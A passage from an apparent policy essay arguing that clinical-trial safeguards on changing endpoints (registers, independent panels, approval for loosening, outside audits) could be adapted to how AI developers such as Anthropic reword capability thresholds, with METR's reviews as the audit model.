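The models are the same in every row. A reader who saw only the last row would learn that the company had not reached its threshold, but not that it had passed two earlier versions of that threshold.

The real figures may have a similar pattern. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025. If that period was faster than the 2018–2024 average, which is the version 3.0 baseline, then the pace has more than doubled against that baseline. But METR's estimate was very uncertain, its measure may not match the one Anthropic had in mind in February, and the old wording also required a model to be responsible for the speed-up.

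Even consecutive reports are hard to compare if the wording of a threshold changes between them and results aren't reported under both versions. Anthropic assessed its models under one wording in February and another in August, so a reader who compares the two Risk Reports is comparing the definitions as well as the models.

Anthropic could also report whether its models have crossed AI R&D-4, a threshold it removed in February that concerned replacing an entry-level researcher. According to Mowshowitz, a substantial number of engineers cited in the August report thought models might fully replace junior employees within several months. The company is evidently still collecting evidence similar to what the old test called for, so reporting a result should take little extra work.

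Outsiders can do some of this scoring. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, applied the July wording to METR's public findings and judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. METR had said in its review that a crossing was plausible as of mid-July, nearly four months earlier, so the two judgements may not conflict. But she could make her judgement only because METR had published enough information, and few outsiders could work out the result under a definition no longer in use.

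Reporting under both the old and new definitions carries over unchanged, and it may be the most useful tool for the effort it takes. A developer could report under both for a year after each change, and under the original wording for as long as anyone can measure it. The longer comparison would catch slow drift that fixing a threshold for each model would miss. It would stop being informative once every model passed the old test easily, but readers would have seen when that happened.

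### Conditions written in advance and an independent panel

ISCHEMIA's protocol named a trigger for changing the endpoint, and a panel that had not seen results by treatment group judged whether to act on it. Developers can foresee some reasons they will want to change a threshold. A test may become so easy that even harmless models pass it, biologists may learn that a different step is the hard part of making a weapon, or readers may find the wording ambiguous.

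Anthropic has already set one group of conditions in advance. In an appendix to version 3.4, it says what it will do if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, if they all have strong safeguards, or if one of them adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match. These conditions govern its duties but not when it may reword a threshold, and Anthropic itself judges whether they apply.

Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers, which makes it look like a natural choice of panel. But the company also briefs it regularly on capability evaluations, so it is more like a trial's data monitoring committee. Evans would keep that committee out of the choice of endpoint because it has seen interim results.

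A separate panel could receive only the old wording, the proposed wording and the reasons for the change. The July revision would have suited such a panel well, because whether fast but steady progress should count depends on what the threshold is for, and a specialist can judge that without the company's data. The panel's members would still know roughly what released models can do, so blinding would carry over only in partial form.

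### Approval for loosening and a fast route for tightening

European approval of protocol changes works because an authority can refuse a change, must answer within a set time, and holds the sponsor to the existing protocol in the meantime. Anthropic's board can refuse a change to the company's policy, but the board is part of the company, and no law yet gives an outsider that power. Without such a law, a developer could at most promise to wait for an outside panel's published opinion before making a change.

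If a legislature requires approval for threshold changes, it should do so only for those that loosen a threshold. Missing a danger is usually the more harmful error for AI, so a developer that wants stricter rules should not have to wait. Trials have a similar exception for immediate hazards, but the one for AI can be broader because a developer has little commercial reason to invent a stricter threshold. The developer could act at once and notify the authority within seven days, as European sponsors do after urgent safety measures.

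To tell tightening from loosening, reviewers could count a revision as tightening if every model that met the old threshold would also meet the new one, and send any other revision through the slower approval route. Under this rule, the July change to the research threshold would have needed approval, because a model or trend could meet the old wording but not the new.

The May change to the weapons threshold is a harder case because Anthropic lowered the scale of harm that counted but also required a model to substitute for a scarce specialist. Mowshowitz worries that this requirement leaves out other ways a model could help. Under a two-speed system, Anthropic could have adopted the lower scale of harm immediately and submitted the rest of the revision for review.

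A fast route for tightening thresholds could also discourage caution. If reversing a false alarm takes months of paperwork, a developer may prefer not to tighten a threshold at all. It would help if the stricter threshold lapsed after, say, 90 days unless the developer chose to keep it. Anthropic does not always need a new threshold to act cautiously, because its policy has said explicitly since April that the company may pause development whenever it thinks fit.

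The fast route therefore carries over with a wider scope. Approval carries over only for loosening, and only with a law behind it.

### A binding agreement

The FDA can agree in advance to a trial's endpoint because it will later decide whether to approve the drug. The sponsor gives up some freedom to change its plan and gets some assurance about that decision. This tool does not carry over at present because no American agency decides whether a frontier model may go on sale, so none can offer a similar assurance. If Congress gave an agency that power, the agency and a developer could agree on thresholds for one model at a time, with an exception for important new evidence.

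Anthropic could adopt a weaker substitute now by extending an existing promise to its thresholds. It already says it will "strive to avoid" making its roadmap goals less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them. Critics could quote the extended promise if Anthropic broke it, though nobody could enforce it.

### Outside audit with a right of reply

METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports are the closest equivalent in AI to COMPare's audit. They go deeper than COMPare could because METR sees private evidence, but Anthropic has more control over what METR may publish.

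The terms of these reviews have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of their review. Anthropic did neither, and their conclusions did not change after its feedback. They worked only from the company's internal report and expected the terms to be different in future. For the November review of automated research, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

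That disclosure matters for the November declaration because Anthropic based the declaration partly on what it expected from future models, and Zinner points out that the evidence METR could not share included forecasts for future models. Readers still cannot check missing evidence when an auditor is allowed to report that it is missing.

METR has also found a good way to handle a company's replies. In May, it published two reviews of the February report's section on automated research. One assessed the section as METR had received it, and the other allowed for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommended the original review to readers and described the differences in an appendix. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Because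 METR published both reviews instead of quietly revising the first, readers can see how far the company's response changed the assessment.

Auditing threshold changes would require a few additions to the existing reviews. Under version 3.4, external reviewers examine the evidence, reasoning and redactions in a Risk Report, but Anthropic does not specifically ask them to judge changes in thresholds. Anthropic also commissions a roughly annual outside check on whether it followed its own procedures, and this check could cover the amendment record. Mowshowitz notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust did not use its power to request an outside review of the August report. An audit that the company or its Trust must decide to hold is weaker than COMPare, whose team did not need anyone's permission.

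Auditing carries over with some changes. The auditor needs access to private results and must not be subject to a company veto. The company should publish its reply alongside the findings.

| Tool | What AI already has | What is missing | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated register | Company archives and legal duties to publish | An outside archive and precise entries | Yes, almost unchanged |
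| Declared change | A section in Anthropic's August report | A duty to include it | Yes |
| Evans's questions | Stated reasons and a named approval process | What the decision makers had seen | Yes, with one question rewritten |
| Advance conditions and a panel | Conditions about competitors | Conditions for rewording, and judges who have not seen the results | In altered form |
| Approval | Approval by the company's own board | An outside authority that can refuse | For loosening only, with a law |
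| Binding agreement | Nothing comparable | A regulator whose decision matters to the developer | Not at present |
| Fast protective route | Freedom to tighten or pause | A rule for telling tightening from loosening | Yes, with a wider scope |
| Both definitions | Old versions that outsiders can try to apply | A duty to report both verdicts | Yes |
| Audit and reply | METR's reviews | A regular check on threshold changes, free of vetoes | In altered form |

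### The case against the heavier tools

Approval takes time, and AI developers revise their policies quickly. After version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic put four revisions into effect in under five months, each 27 to 43 days after the last. A European trial authority can take 49 days to review a change, even if it has no questions. If each review took that long, every one of those revisions would still have been under review when the next was due.

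However, only changes that loosen a threshold would have to wait, and the developer could go on releasing models under the old one. In July, waiting would probably have been a modest burden. If Anthropic had met the threshold under the earlier wording, it would have had to carry out security and monitoring projects that it had already planned, and perhaps undergo an outside review. It might also have had to delay development, but only if it had a clear lead over its competitors, or if all those with similar models had strong safeguards that it had not yet matched. Waiting is a greater burden where a threshold triggers a pause or expensive safeguards, but developers also have the strongest motive to move the threshold in those cases.

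A slow procedure can also keep a mistaken rule in place. Anthropic concluded after a year that its original autonomy threshold was too cautious, and an approval rule might have kept it in force for longer. False alarms do harm, for example when filters block legitimate biologists. Mowshowitz accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, because nobody could risk writing strict rules if they were permanent. But he thinks the bar for changing them should be much higher than it is, especially when an event is about to trigger them, and that companies should put up with some drawbacks even when a rule has come to look foolish. A time limit on reviews would reduce those drawbacks. With the fast route, the mistakes left in place would mostly be thresholds that were too strict.

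A harder objection to answer is that developers would write vaguer thresholds. If they need permission to change a number, they may replace it with a phrase such as "significantly help", which they can reinterpret whenever they like. Something similar happened in 2024, when Anthropic dropped prespecified tests partly because they changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance. Medicine has not solved the problem either, since many registered outcomes lack a detail needed to define them.

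Regulators could reject entries that lack SPIRIT's four details and treat a new interpretation as a change. An auditor could also apply the reasonable reading least favourable to the developer, much as courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. The more readings an entry allowed, the more false alarms the auditor would raise, just as a company with ten endpoints finds more false successes. Developers could avoid these false alarms by being precise, so they would have less incentive to be vague, but somebody would still have to decide which readings were reasonable.

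Finally, a company can abandon a voluntary framework that has become too burdensome. Williams and Freund's objection to commitments a company will not keep applies equally to a promise to seek approval. Firm commitments can still produce results, and Anthropic said in its post on version 3.0 that the ASL-3 safeguards its old policy required had proved feasible overall. But it would take a law to hold a company to approval requirements or binding agreements if it wanted to leave. Because Anthropic keeps its legal obligations in a separate compliance framework, such a law would have to cover whichever document determines a model's safeguards.
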